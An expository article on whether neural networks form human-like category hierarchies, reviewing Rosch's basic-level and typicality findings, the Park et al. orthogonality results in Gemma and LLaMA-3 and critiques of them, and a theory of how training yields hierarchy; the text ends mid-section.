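# Whether neural networks form hierarchical, human-like categories and priorities, and what interpretability methods show

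## What are hierarchy and priority in human concepts, and what would count as finding them in a network?

A category hierarchy, or taxonomy, is a set of categories nested by the relation "is a kind of". A robin is a kind of bird and a bird is a kind of animal, so *bird* is the parent category of *robin* and a child category of *animal*. Because the categories are nested, someone who learns that birds have four-chambered hearts can apply the fact to a bird species they have never seen. People also give some distinctions more weight than others. Whether a creature is a bird or a fish usually matters more to them than whether it is brown or grey. The priority of a distinction is how much it counts in a system's internal states, judgments or outputs. Using the word does not imply that the system has goals or values.

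Artificial neural networks are programs made up largely of adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers in many small steps, each of which reduces the error on some examples. Language models are trained mainly to predict the next piece of a text, and image classifiers to match photographs to labels from a list. Neither procedure normally includes a taxonomy. For example, an image classifier may have separate labels for robin, hen and fire engine, but the list doesn't show that two of them are birds. Researchers have nonetheless looked for nested categories and human-like weightings inside such networks, using methods from interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks work internally. They compare what they find with human concepts, which are less tidy than the robin example suggests.

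### The basic level

In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) argued that one middle level of a human taxonomy, which they named the basic level, is the most useful. They noted that attributes tend to occur together. Creatures with feathers, for example, are more likely to have wings than creatures with fur. A broad category such as *furniture* covers many different combinations of attributes, so its members share little. A narrow category such as *kitchen chair* shares nearly all its attributes with *living-room chair*, so the extra precision adds little. *Chair* is at the basic level because its members have much in common with one another and not much in common with anything else.

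They expressed this through cue validity. An attribute is a valid cue to a category to the extent that members of that category have it and members of other categories don't. The basic level is where the sum of the cue validities of a category's attributes is highest. This sum is not a probability. If it were, the broadest category would always score highest, since every chair is also furniture.

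To test the idea, Rosch and her co-workers asked 200 students to write down the attributes of 90 kinds of object in nine taxonomies. Twenty students saw each name, and an attribute counted if at least six of them listed it. For *furniture*, three attributes passed. Categories at the basic level, such as *chair*, averaged 9.0, and narrower ones, such as *kitchen chair*, averaged 10.3, so most of the gain came between the broad level and the basic one. When students heard a name and then had to confirm that a picture matched it, they were fastest with the basic name, taking 535 milliseconds, compared with 591 for the broader name and 659 for the narrower one. When asked to name pictures, they gave the basic name more than 98 percent of the time. Three-year-olds were asked to pick the two pictures "that are the same kind of thing" out of three, which guessing would get right a third of the time.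 They were right 99 percent of the time when the pair shared a basic category, such as two cats, and 55 percent when it shared only a broader one.

Rosch and colleagues (1976) expected oak, trout and eagle to be basic, as work on folk names for plants and animals suggested, but the students they tested behaved as if the basic level were *tree*, *fish* and *bird*. They wondered whether a fish specialist would have answered differently. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) later compared how people categorised objects inside and outside their field of expertise. Within their field, people categorised objects at the narrower level as fast as at the basic level, and used the narrower names as often. The basic level therefore depends on a person's knowledge as well as on the objects themselves. This complicates any comparison with a language model, whose training text comes from both experts and novices.

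### Typicality

Members of a category also differ in typicality, which is how good an example of the category people judge them to be. Uyeda and Mandler (1980), in *Prototypicality norms for 28 semantic categories*, had 50 students per category rate items from 1 (a very good example) to 7 (a very poor one). Robins averaged 2.16 as birds, and chickens averaged 4.32. Chairs averaged 1.24 as furniture, and pictures averaged 5.32. The tomato appeared in two categories and averaged 3.28 as a vegetable and 5.28 as a fruit.

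Shared attributes explain typicality better than familiarity does. As the textbook chapter *5.2 Nature of Categories* points out, a person may see rugs and tables every day and still find the table a much better example of furniture. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) had students list the attributes of twenty items from each of six categories. They scored each attribute by the number of items in the category that had it, and each item by the sum of its attributes' scores. The ranking by these sums closely matched the ranking by typicality, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.94. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had two. Almost no attribute belonged to all twenty members of any category, which counts against the view that a category is a list of necessary features.

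Rosch and Mervis also turned students' similarity ratings into a map in which similar items lie close together. In all five categories they mapped, the items with the greatest family resemblance lay nearest the centre. If a network had human-like categories, we would expect its representation of robins to lie nearer the centre of its bird representations than its representation of chickens. Simply dividing birds from non-birds would not capture this difference.

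### Human concepts are not a strict tree

In a strict tree, if every X is a Y and every Y is a Z, then every X is a Z. People do not reliably follow this rule. Hampton (1982), in *A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories*, asked twenty students whether various objects belonged to narrower categories such as *chair*, and separately whether those objects and the narrower categories belonged to *furniture*. The students agreed that chairs are furniture, but about half of them also said that a car seat is a chair and is not furniture. Inconsistent answers of this kind made up 22 percent of the relevant cases, and 21 percent in a second experiment with other students and eight broad categories. In the second experiment, fifteen students counted clocks as furniture, and fourteen of them said that Big Ben is a clock but not furniture.

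Hampton chose objects likely to show the effect, so the percentages don't indicate how common it is in ordinary thought. He also considered whether the students were merely switching between two meanings of a word, as someone might when calling a rocky ledge a *shelf*. If so, the students who answered consistently should have denied that the ledge was a shelf. About half of the items he checked fit that explanation. For the other half, the consistent students placed the object in both the narrower and the broader category, which ambiguity does not explain.

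His explanation is that people compare features and do not check whether one class lies inside another. Chairs resemble furniture because they have legs and stand in homes. Car seats resemble chairs because they have a back and people sit on them. These two sets of shared features barely overlap, so car seats bear little resemblance to furniture. On this account, "chairs are furniture" means that chairs typically are furniture, so a counterexample does not refute it. The students in the second experiment rated the broad statements again after encountering the counterexamples and showed no sign of changing their minds.

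Human categories also don't always fit a single tree, because one item can belong to two categories when neither contains the other. *Food for thought* (Ross and Murphy, 1999) found that people organise foods both by kind, such as vegetables or meats, and by occasion, such as breakfast foods or snacks. People sorted foods mainly by kind, and kind came to mind more readily, but they drew inferences from both systems and found them useful for different inferences. *An Apple is More Than Just a Fruit* (Nguyen and Murphy, 2003) found that four-year-olds can already place the same food in both types of category.

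Whether a network's categories are hierarchical is a separate question from whether they are human-like. Researchers often take their reference hierarchy from WordNet, a hand-built database of English words linked by "is a kind of" and other relations. If a language model classified car seats as not furniture, a test based on a strict tree would score that as an error, even though half of Hampton's students gave the same answer.

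### A formula for priority

Psychologists have a standard way to write down how much a distinction counts. In the generalized context model, which Robert Nosofsky developed in the 1980s from earlier work by Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer, each item is a point with a value on each of several dimensions, and the similarity of items x and y is

similarity(x, y) = exp(−c × Σₖ wₖ |xₖ − yₖ|)

The term |xₖ − yₖ| is the gap between the two items on dimension k. The weight wₖ sets how much that dimension counts, and the number c sets how fast similarity falls with distance. In the version in *Recency is sufficient for reconciling categorisation and memory*, the weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, so more attention to one dimension leaves less for the others.

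An example with two dimensions shows what the weights do. The first dimension is how fish-like an animal's body is, and the second is how mammalian its physiology is. With invented values, the dolphin is at (0.9, 0.9), the shark at (1, 0) and the cow at (0, 1). The dolphin differs from the shark by 0.1 in body and 0.9 in physiology, and from the cow by 0.9 and 0.1. If body has a weight of 0.8 and physiology 0.2, the dolphin's distance to the shark is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, and its distance to the cow is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. With c = 2, the similarities are 0.59 and 0.23, so the dolphin is grouped with the shark. Swapping the weights swaps the similarities, and the dolphin is then grouped with the cow, although the animals' values stay the same. A child and a zoologist could likewise agree on every fact about the three animals and still group them differently, because they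 weight the dimensions differently.

To classify an item, Nosofsky's model adds up the item's similarity to every remembered member of a category, then divides that sum by the item's total similarity to the remembered members of all the categories. ALCOVE, a small network that the psychologist John Kruschke built on this model, learns from examples which dimensions are relevant to the task, so the experimenter doesn't have to supply the weights.

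The model also shows that a system can behave as though it stores a summary of a category when it stores only individual cases, so inferring inner structure from behaviour is risky. In *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, Nosofsky re-examined an experiment in which students learned to assign descriptions of people to two clubs. Afterwards, the students were most confident when classifying the two descriptions that best summed up the groups, although they had never seen them in training. But the descriptions they were most confident of having seen before were ones that had appeared often in training. Other psychologists had concluded that people store abstract information about a category alongside the individual cases. Nosofsky's model stores only the cases, yet with one adjustable number it reproduced both patterns, with rank correlations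 of 0.95 for the classification ratings and 0.94 for the recognition ratings.

### What researchers can inspect in a network

Such questions are hard to settle in people because psychologists cannot observe a concept directly in a brain, but researchers can inspect every number in an artificial network. A network processes its input in a series of steps called layers. Each layer passes on a vector, an ordered list of often thousands of numbers. A layer's representation of an input or a word is the vector that encodes it there. Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model has an unembedding vector for each token in its vocabulary. To score a token as the next one, it multiplies its final vector by that token's unembedding vector, number by number, and adds up the products.

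A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a network's representations, such as whether a word names a bird. An intervention is a change researchers make to the network's internal state to test whether the output changes as they predicted. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's representations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction, together with its activation on each input, is called a latent, and researchers hope that many latents will match something a person can name.

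The word *hierarchy* is also commonly used in this field to describe how parts make up wholes. In many image networks, the early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, later ones to textures and parts, and the last to whole objects. Edges make up a wing, and a wing is part of a bird, whereas in a taxonomy a robin is a kind of bird. A taxonomy might sit entirely within one layer, with *robin*, *bird* and *animal* all readable from the same vector. A network could also progress from edges in its third layer to dogs in its fortieth and still place dogs no nearer to cats than to lorries.

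### Three tests of rising strength

The weakest evidence for a category is that a probe, a simple classifier, can decode it from the network's vectors. A linear probe on vectors of d numbers can fit any labelling of up to d + 1 points, unless the points are arranged in a special way. With vectors of 4,096 numbers and a list of 1,000 nouns, it can fit the labels perfectly even if the nouns labelled "bird" are chosen at random. Researchers therefore test probes on words left out of training. But even a good score on those words may reflect something correlated with being a bird, such as appearing in sentences about nests.

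A result is stronger when the structure it finds exceeds what suitable controls produce. Researchers can repeat the measurement with shuffled category labels, random vectors of the same length, an untrained copy of the network, or words of matched frequency. Each control rules out a different alternative explanation. Random vectors are an important control because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.016, where 0 is exactly perpendicular. Two category directions at right angles are therefore evidence of structure only if they are closer to perpendicular than random directions would be. A claim of hierarchy also needs a control for the nesting itself, because birds, fish and tools can form three clusters without birds being closer to fish than to tools.

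Passing both tests does not show that the network uses the structure. To test that, researchers might shift the representation of an animal from the bird region toward the fish region and check whether the model's answers change from feathers to gills while its answers about unrelated matters stay the same. This is the strongest of the tests, but a large enough shift in any direction will disturb a network, so the natural comparison is a random shift of equal size. A null result is also hard to interpret, because the model may keep a second copy of the information somewhere the intervention did not reach.

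### Four senses of priority

Saying that a network gives one distinction priority over another can mean at least four things.

| Sense of priority | What a researcher measures in a network |
|---|---|
| Learned earlier | The point in training at which the distinction first appears |
| Takes up more of the representation | The share of the variation among representations that lies along the distinction |
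| Weighted more in similarity | How far a difference on it lowers the similarity of two items |
| Has more effect on the output | How far the output moves when an intervention changes it |

The categories people learn first are often the ones they use fastest. Rosch and colleagues found that young children sorted basic categories best and that adults named and confirmed them fastest. But the two don't always match. A bird expert presumably learned *bird* long before *song sparrow*, yet Tanaka and Taylor found that experts were just as fast with the narrower categories in their own field as with the basic ones.

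In a network, one distinction can change the internal state more than another and still affect the output less. Suppose two distinctions lie along separate axes of a language model's final state. Going from one side to the other moves the state by 10 units for the first distinction and by 0.5 for the second. If a token's unembedding vector has the value 0.01 on the first axis and 4 on the second, the first distinction shifts that token's score by 0.1 and the second shifts it by 2, which is twenty times as much.

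Size and similarity weight are harder to tell apart. In Nosofsky's formula, doubling a weight has the same result as stretching that axis to twice its length. When researchers compute similarity straight from a network's vectors, the stretch of each axis therefore acts as its weight. The network itself may weight the axes differently, since later layers can amplify a short axis and ignore a long one. Weights fitted to people's judgments reflect whatever the mind does with its representations before it answers. Comparing those weights with the raw spread of a network's vectors leaves out the processing that the network's later layers have yet to do.

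## Do language models arrange word categories as a tree in their output layer?

The last step of a language model is a convenient place to look for a category hierarchy. Later layers may amplify or ignore a pattern in an earlier layer, but only the choice of a token follows the last step. Its arithmetic is also simple enough for proofs. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) worked out what shape nested categories should have in this step if a model can adjust each category separately. They looked for that shape in the openly available models Gemma and LLaMA-3, and concluded that a child category's vector is its parent's vector plus a vector perpendicular to it. Critics replied that categories of random words pass the same test. The exchange strengthened the evidence for one part of the claim and left the evidence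 for other parts about as weak as before.

### From the final vector to the next word

Let λ(x) be the final vector that a model computes for a text x, and γ(y) the unembedding vector of token y. The token's score is the sum of the products of their numbers, known as the dot product and written λ(x) · γ(y). The model turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

P(y | x) = exp(λ(x) · γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x) · γ(y′))

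where the sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary. The sum is the same for all tokens, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

log [P(y₁ | x) / P(y₀ | x)] = λ(x) · (γ(y₁) − γ(y₀))

Adding a vector v to λ(x) changes the log odds between the two tokens by v · (γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)), whatever the text was. If v is perpendicular to the difference between the two unembedding vectors, the odds do not change.

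A vector for the concept *animal* should make animal words more likely without changing their odds relative to each other. Suppose a model continues "I have a" with *dog* 20 percent of the time, *cat* 10 percent and *car* 70 percent. Suppose also that v has a dot product of 2.3 with the vectors for *dog* and *cat*, and 0 with the vector for *car*. Adding v multiplies the odds of each animal against the car by about ten, so the probabilities become 54, 27 and 19 percent. *Dog* is still twice as likely as *cat*.

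### Whitening and the causal inner product

Whether two concepts lie at right angles depends on the choice of coordinates. The model's probabilities depend only on dot products between final vectors and unembedding vectors, so doubling the first number in every unembedding vector and halving it in every final vector would change the angles between words without changing any probabilities. For example, the perpendicular unembedding vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) would become (2, 1) and (2, −1), and the cosine of the angle between them would go from 0 to 0.6.

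In earlier work, Park, Choe and Veitch had proposed choosing the coordinates by meaning. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Language and sex are an example, since English and French each have a word for a king and a word for a queen. A causal inner product is a way of measuring lengths and angles in which causally separable concepts are perpendicular. To estimate one, Park and colleagues whitened the unembedding vectors:

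g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ])

Here E[γ] is the average unembedding vector and Cov(γ) describes how the vectors spread around it. After this change, the vocabulary spreads equally in every direction. Applying the inverse change to the final vectors keeps the model's behaviour the same.

The right angles between parent and child depend on the choice of coordinates. They disappeared when Park and colleagues centred the vectors but did not whiten them. The meaning of the pattern therefore depends on whether whitening is the right way to measure angles between concepts.

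### What a concept vector must do

Park and colleagues define a concept's vector by its effects. Adding any positive multiple of the *animal* vector to the final vector must make an animal word more likely. It must not change causally separable concepts, such as the language of the output, or the concepts underneath *animal*. A vector that also favoured mammals over birds would be a mixture of *animal* and *mammal*.

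This last requirement means that all animal words must have the same dot product with the *animal* vector, v. Adding v changes the log odds between *dog* and *cat* by v · (g(dog) − g(cat)), which is zero only if the two words have the same dot product with v. The same argument applies to every pair of animal words. All the other words must also share a single, lower dot product with v, and a suitable choice of origin makes that value zero. Park and colleagues then set the length of v equal to the dot product of any animal word with a unit vector in the same direction, so the dot product of v with any animal word equals the length of v squared.

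Vectors can be meaningfully added or subtracted only if their lengths are known as well as their directions. Once the lengths are fixed, subtracting the *mammal* vector from the *bird* vector gives a vector that raises the probability of bird words relative to mammal words.

In its exact form, the theory does not allow for differences in typicality. *Robin* and *chicken* would have the same score on the *bird* vector, although the students in Uyeda and Mandler's study rated robins as much better examples of birds. Park and colleagues expect training to produce only approximate equality, with the scores of a category's words scattered around a common value and the spread small compared with the distance to the other words. The scatter could include differences in typicality, but the tests of the theory did not measure them.

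The theory also defines hierarchy as set inclusion, so *bird* falls under *animal* if every token that names a bird also names an animal. The categories Hampton's students used do not fit this definition, because the students counted car seats as chairs but not as furniture.

### Why the addition is perpendicular to the parent

Take *bird* as the child and *animal* as the parent. The *animal* vector does not change the odds between a bird word and some other animal word, so it is perpendicular to the gap between those two words. Now subtract the *animal* vector from the *bird* vector. The resulting vector raises birds relative to other animals and does not change the odds between words for things that are not animals. It therefore represents the contrast "a bird rather than another animal". Under a causal inner product, the vector for a contrast points the same way as the gaps between the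 words on its two sides. The *animal* vector is perpendicular to those gaps, so it is perpendicular to the difference between *bird* and *animal*:

animal · (bird − animal) = 0

Park and colleagues prove three statements. The *animal* vector is perpendicular to the difference between the vectors of two of its children, such as *bird* and *mammal*. The difference between *animal* and *plant* is perpendicular to the difference between *bird* and *mammal*. Along a chain such as *organism*, *animal*, *bird*, each step from one vector to the next is perpendicular to the following step.

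If this holds, the *bird* vector is the *animal* vector plus a perpendicular refinement, and the *eagle* vector adds another refinement to that. By Pythagoras' theorem, a narrower category then has a longer vector than its parent. For example, a parent vector of length 3 plus a refinement of length 4 gives a child vector of length 5.

A category with several values, such as {mammal, bird, reptile, fish}, corresponds to a polytope, the shape whose corners are the vectors for those values. In this example it is a tetrahedron, as long as the four corners do not lie in one plane. The polytope for kinds of animal is perpendicular to the line that joins *plant* to *animal*, so a model could move between kinds of animal without moving between animals and plants.

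The proof shows that if a model has vectors that satisfy the definition exactly, those vectors are at right angles to each other. Experiments are needed to determine whether a trained model has such vectors, even approximately.

### The tests on Gemma and LLaMA-3

Park and colleagues ran their main tests on Gemma-2B, a small Google model with a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and unembedding vectors of 2,048 numbers. They took their categories from WordNet and included in each one all the words from its subcategories, so *dog* counted under both *mammal* and *animal*. They added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms, then kept the categories with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories. When a WordNet category had more than one parent, they used only one.

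Park and colleagues estimated each category's vector with a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for separating groups. It looks for a direction on which the category's words have high and similar scores. They fitted each vector to 70 percent of the category's words and tested it on the other 30 percent. They divided the scores by the vector's squared length, after which words in the category should score about 1 and other words about 0. For most categories, the held-out words scored near 1 on average and random words near 0. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors, so that each word received some other word's vector, the held-out words scored near 0. This shows that the method doesn't find such a direction for just any list of words.

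Random words are an easy comparison, though, because few of them are animals. Their scores do not show whether *dog* scores 0 on the *bird* vector, as the exact theory requires. Park and colleagues also found that sibling categories such as *bird* and *mammal* have similar vectors, which suggests that mammal words score somewhat above 0 on *bird*.

The similarity between sibling categories is good evidence of nesting. Across the noun hierarchy, categories close together in WordNet had vectors with high cosine similarity. Shuffling the words made siblings' vectors nearly perpendicular, while parents and children stayed similar because they share words. Siblings mostly don't share words, so shared words cannot explain their similarity before shuffling.

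In another test, researchers added the vector for a contrast between two broad categories and computed how the log odds changed. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the change over all word pairs.

| Contrast added | Change between the broad categories | Narrower contrast | Change in the narrower contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
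| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word against a plant word by about 170. The odds of a mammal word against a reptile word hardly change on average, but the standard deviation of 1.22 means that the odds for a typical pair rise or fall by a factor of about three.

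These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The change in log odds is a dot product of fixed vectors, so it does not depend on the text and can be calculated without generating any. For this test, Park and colleagues also fitted the vectors to all the words in each category, including the mammal and reptile words they then used to measure the change. The fitting method favours directions on which all animal words score alike, so a small average difference between mammals and reptiles is partly a result of the fit.

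For the right angle between a parent and the step to its child, they computed the cosine of the angle between the two vectors for every noun category. The cosines were close to 0. For random vectors in 2,048 dimensions the typical size is about 0.02, so this might look like no result at all. But the condition is stricter than it seems. Written out, it is

child · parent = parent · parent

which means that the part of the child's vector lying along the parent is exactly one copy of the parent. Unrelated vectors fail this condition. If the child and the parent are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the parent and the step from parent to child is −0.71. When Park and colleagues gave each child a randomly chosen parent, the cosines did indeed move far from 0.

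The results were similar for Gemma's verbs and for the noun hierarchy in LLaMA-3-8B, a larger model from Meta. The comparison with random parents shows that high dimensionality alone does not explain the results. The way the vectors are computed still might, because a true parent shares words with its child and a random parent usually does not.

### Invented categories also produce right angles

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2024), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argued that the method produces its pattern from almost any input. They ran the original code on five nonsense categories of about a hundred words each, one of which began with *toaster*, *penguin*, *jelly*, *cactus* and *submarine*. The plots looked much like those for animals. They also replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random, untrained ones and again obtained the right angles and the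 polytopes. If untrained vectors produce the same pattern, the pattern does not show what a model learned in training.

Their explanation starts from whitening, which pushes the vectors of different words towards being perpendicular. Imagine a vocabulary of six tokens whose whitened vectors a, b, c, d, e and f all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Invent a category called *blegg* that contains the first three tokens, and a child category called *lant* that contains only the first. By the rule for lengths, the parent's vector is (a + b + c)/3 and the child's is a. The step from parent to child is

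a − (a + b + c)/3 = (2a − b − c)/3

and its dot product with the parent is (2 − 1 − 1)/9 = 0. The right angle is exact, although the categories mean nothing. The post by Golechha and colleagues gives the parent as a + b + c. Without the factor 1/3 the dot product is −2, so the example needs this correction, but with it the argument goes through.

In this toy vocabulary, every nesting satisfies the theorem, even an invented one, whichever tokens we choose. The average of n perpendicular unit vectors has a dot product of 1/n with each of them, so it also has a dot product of 1/n with the average of any subset and with itself. The difference between a subset's average and the whole set's average is therefore perpendicular to the whole set's average.

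Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening cannot make all its word vectors exactly perpendicular. Golechha and colleagues pointed out that random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and that invented hierarchies should therefore approximately pass a test for perpendicularity.

The scatterplots in the original paper have another weakness. A reader commenting on the post by Golechha and colleagues noted that the *animal* and *mammal* axes of one plot were computed from the mammal words themselves, so those words were bound to land high on both. The reader also said that the code removed the part of the second axis that lay along the first before drawing it, which would make the two axes perpendicular for any pair of categories.

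### Estimating parent and child from different words

Kiho Park, the first author of the original paper, agreed in a reply under the critique that the first experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and a revised version added them. One was the shuffle of the unembedding vectors, which keeps the size and nesting of the categories but fills them with arbitrary words. A child category might contain *dog*, *sandwich* and *running*, and its parent those three words plus *France*, *scientist* and *diamond*.

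When Park and colleagues used all the words, the shuffled categories showed the right angles just as the real ones did. The critics were right about this version of the test. The right angles appear because the parent category's word list contains the child's, so they would appear even if the categories were meaningless.

Estimating the parent and the child from different words removes this effect. In the six-token example, the child *lant* still has the vector a, but the parent's estimate comes only from the other two tokens and is (b + c)/2. The step from parent to child is a − (b + c)/2, and its dot product with the parent is −1/2. The step has length 1.22 and the parent has length 0.71, so the cosine is about −0.58 and the two vectors are no longer at right angles.

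The right angle can remain if the words have something in common. Suppose that each of the three vectors also contains a shared part of length 3, perpendicular to all the individual parts. The shared part is in both estimates, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. The dot product is still −1/2, but the parent's vector is now 3.08 long, and the cosine shrinks to −0.13. With more words in each sample, the individual parts average out and the cosine moves closer to 0. Unlike the original test, the split therefore distinguishes words that share a real *animal* component from arbitrary words, which lose the right angle.

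Park and colleagues applied a milder form of this split to WordNet. For each category, they independently drew 70 percent of its words and estimated the vector from those. Cosines stayed near 0 for the real categories but moved to about −0.2 for the shuffled ones. In 2,048 dimensions, a cosine of −0.2 is about nine times the typical size for random vectors.

The shuffled figure is closer to zero than −0.58 because the samples still overlap. A word in the child's sample has a 70 percent chance of also being in the parent's sample. If all word vectors were perpendicular to each other and the child had half its parent's words, the expected cosine would be −0.24. With a fifth of the parent's words, it would be −0.14. The reported −0.2 is about what this much overlap should produce. Samples with no words in common would be a cleaner test, but the comparison is still fair. The real and shuffled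 categories overlap to the same degree, and only the shuffled ones lose the right angle.

Set inclusion alone therefore does not explain the result for parents and children. Bird words in Gemma share a component with other animal words and have, on average, about as much of it as animal words in general. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, repeated the test on Gemma with independent 70 percent samples and also found cosines close to, but not exactly, zero. They found the same pattern in a model built only on how often words appear near each other, so the right angles may not require a mechanism specific to hierarchy.

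Park and colleagues ran the controls for the theorem's statements that a parent is perpendicular to the step to its child and that successive steps along a chain are perpendicular to each other. The theorem also states that a parent is perpendicular to the difference between two of its children, but this is easier to satisfy by chance. Three unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space nearly satisfy it, so the plots of animals and plants that illustrate it add little evidence.

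The tests also do not show that the categories form a strict tree. The theorem applies to any parent that contains a child, and a child could have two parents, neither of which contains the other. Because Park and colleagues used only one parent for each category, we cannot tell from their results whether a word such as *bagel* has separate components for *bread* and *breakfast food*. Ross and Murphy found this kind of double membership in people.

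### Polytopes

The claim about polytopes has less support. Park and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their first version, which tested only Gemma, that simple categorical concepts are simplices. A simplex is the simplest shape in a given number of dimensions, such as a triangle or a tetrahedron. They argued that if the vectors for three exclusive categories lay on one line, no movement along that line could raise the third category's probability without changing the odds between the first two. A model that can set all three probabilities freely therefore needs vectors that form a triangle.

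But almost any three vectors form a triangle, and almost any four form a tetrahedron, because a few random points in 2,048 dimensions almost never fall on the same line or plane. As expected, Golechha and colleagues found simplices for their nonsense categories. The final version of the original paper refers to polytopes in its abstract and moves the argument about simplices to an appendix. It defines a category's polytope as the solid spanned by the vectors of the category's values, so every category has one.

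The prediction that each category's words gather at its corner is more informative. In his reply, Park pointed to this prediction and acknowledged that the words in the plots were slightly dispersed. The held-out words that score near 1 on their own category's vector give the prediction some support. A stronger test would check whether held-out bird words cluster more tightly around the *bird* corner than shuffled words do, and whether they stay away from the *mammal* and *fish* corners. The published polytope plots have no such control.

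### Joy and sadness

Golechha and colleagues also tested opposites. They made a list of emotion words and plotted the words for joy against a *sadness* axis. They expected negative values because joy is the opposite of sadness, but the words spread around zero. In their view, coordinates that make opposites look unrelated are a poor basis for studying or steering a model.

Park answered that the plot had not used a vector for *joy*. He estimated both vectors from the critics' word lists and found a cosine of 0.22 between *joy* and *sadness*. The cosine between *sadness* and the difference vector (*sadness* minus *joy*) was 0.68. By these numbers, the two emotion vectors are slightly similar, rather than opposite or perpendicular.

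Some similarity makes sense because joy and sadness are both emotions, and words of both kinds become more likely after "She was overcome with". If *emotion* is the parent, each child should contain the *emotion* vector plus a refinement, and any opposition should appear in the refinements. Suppose the *emotion* vector has length 1 and the refinements for joy and sadness have length 0.8 and point in exactly opposite directions. The cosine between *joy* and *sadness* is then (1 − 0.64)/(1 + 0.64), or 0.22. But refinements of length 1.9 at right angles to each other also give a cosine of 0.22. The number Park reported could therefore reflect either complete opposition within a shared category or no opposition at all. Estimating the *emotion* vector from separate words and subtracting it from both children would distinguish the two cases.

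The difference between the *joy* and *sadness* vectors, which the theory already provides, can be used to steer in both directions. Subtracting the *sadness* vector alone would make sad words less likely, but it would not favour joy over anger or over words unrelated to emotion.

### Odds, single words and the last layer

Park and Veitch later questioned part of their own approach. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) note that the odds between two words can stay constant while their probabilities change. In the dog, cat and car example, the odds between *dog* and *cat* stayed at two to one while the probability of each nearly tripled. An *animal* vector is meant to have this effect, but when the aim is to replace one word with another, other words can gain probability by accident.

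Park, Nief and colleagues tested two ways of changing Gemma-3-4B's predictions, using a sentence that ended "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Adding a vector meant to turn plain verbs into their third-person forms should move probability from *maintain* to *maintains*, but along the way a good deal of it went to the unrelated word *to*. A method that follows curved paths, measuring distance by the change in the output probabilities, sent less probability to unrelated words. The researchers concluded that a flat geometry, with the same straight lines and angles everywhere, cannot capture all the semantic structure. The right angles between word categories may still be real, but they don't fully predict what happens when someone adds a category's vector to a model's final state.

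The method also works only for concepts that a list of single tokens can define. Each token has one unembedding vector, so *bat* has the same vector whether it means the animal or the baseball bat. The method cannot handle names that take several tokens, or ideas such as truthfulness that no list of words picks out. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, objects that a list of members also leaves out the attributes that make something a member, such as having feathers or laying eggs, and proposes defining categories by sets of attributes instead. The result is a lattice, a structure in which any two categories have both a common parent and an intersection, and one category can have several parents.

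Finally, the whitening step uses the unembedding vectors, and Park and colleagues note that it works only for the final layer. A tree could exist among the output words even if the earlier layers, which compute the next-word prediction, made no use of it. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) looked for hierarchy in intermediate layers and included names that span several tokens, such as *Babe Ruth* under *baseball player*.

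## Why would training produce a hierarchy of categories?

Park and colleagues derived the right angles in Gemma's output layer from what a category vector should do, but they did not explain why training would produce such vectors. There are two mathematical explanations, one based on how a small network learns which properties things have, and the other on counts of which words appear near each other in text. In both, things that are close together in a taxonomy have more in common. A broad distinction such as animal versus plant therefore accounts for more of the data than a narrow one such as canary versus salmon, and training favours whatever accounts for most of the data.

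### A network that learns about four living things

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, analysed networks in which each layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. A single layer can compute anything that two such layers can, but learning follows a different course with two layers, and the equations that describe it can still be solved exactly.

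Suppose a network has to learn this table, where 1 means that the item has the property.

| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The input identifies the item, and the network outputs a score for each property. After each example, training changes the weights slightly to reduce the squared error. If the steps are small and the weights start near zero, the course of learning depends only on the correlations between items and properties. For simplicity, we can use the table itself as the correlation matrix.

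The singular value decomposition splits such a matrix into a sum of simpler parts, called modes. Each mode links a pattern across the items to a pattern across the properties, and its singular value s measures the strength of the link. We can find the singular values here by counting shared properties. The canary has three properties and shares two with the salmon, one with the oak and one with the rose.

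- The pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) treats all living things alike. Its squared strength is 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7.
- The pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) separates animals from plants. Its squared strength is 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3.
- The pattern (1, −1, 0, 0) separates the canary from the salmon. Its squared strength is 3 − 2 = 1, and the pattern that separates the oak from the rose has the same strength.

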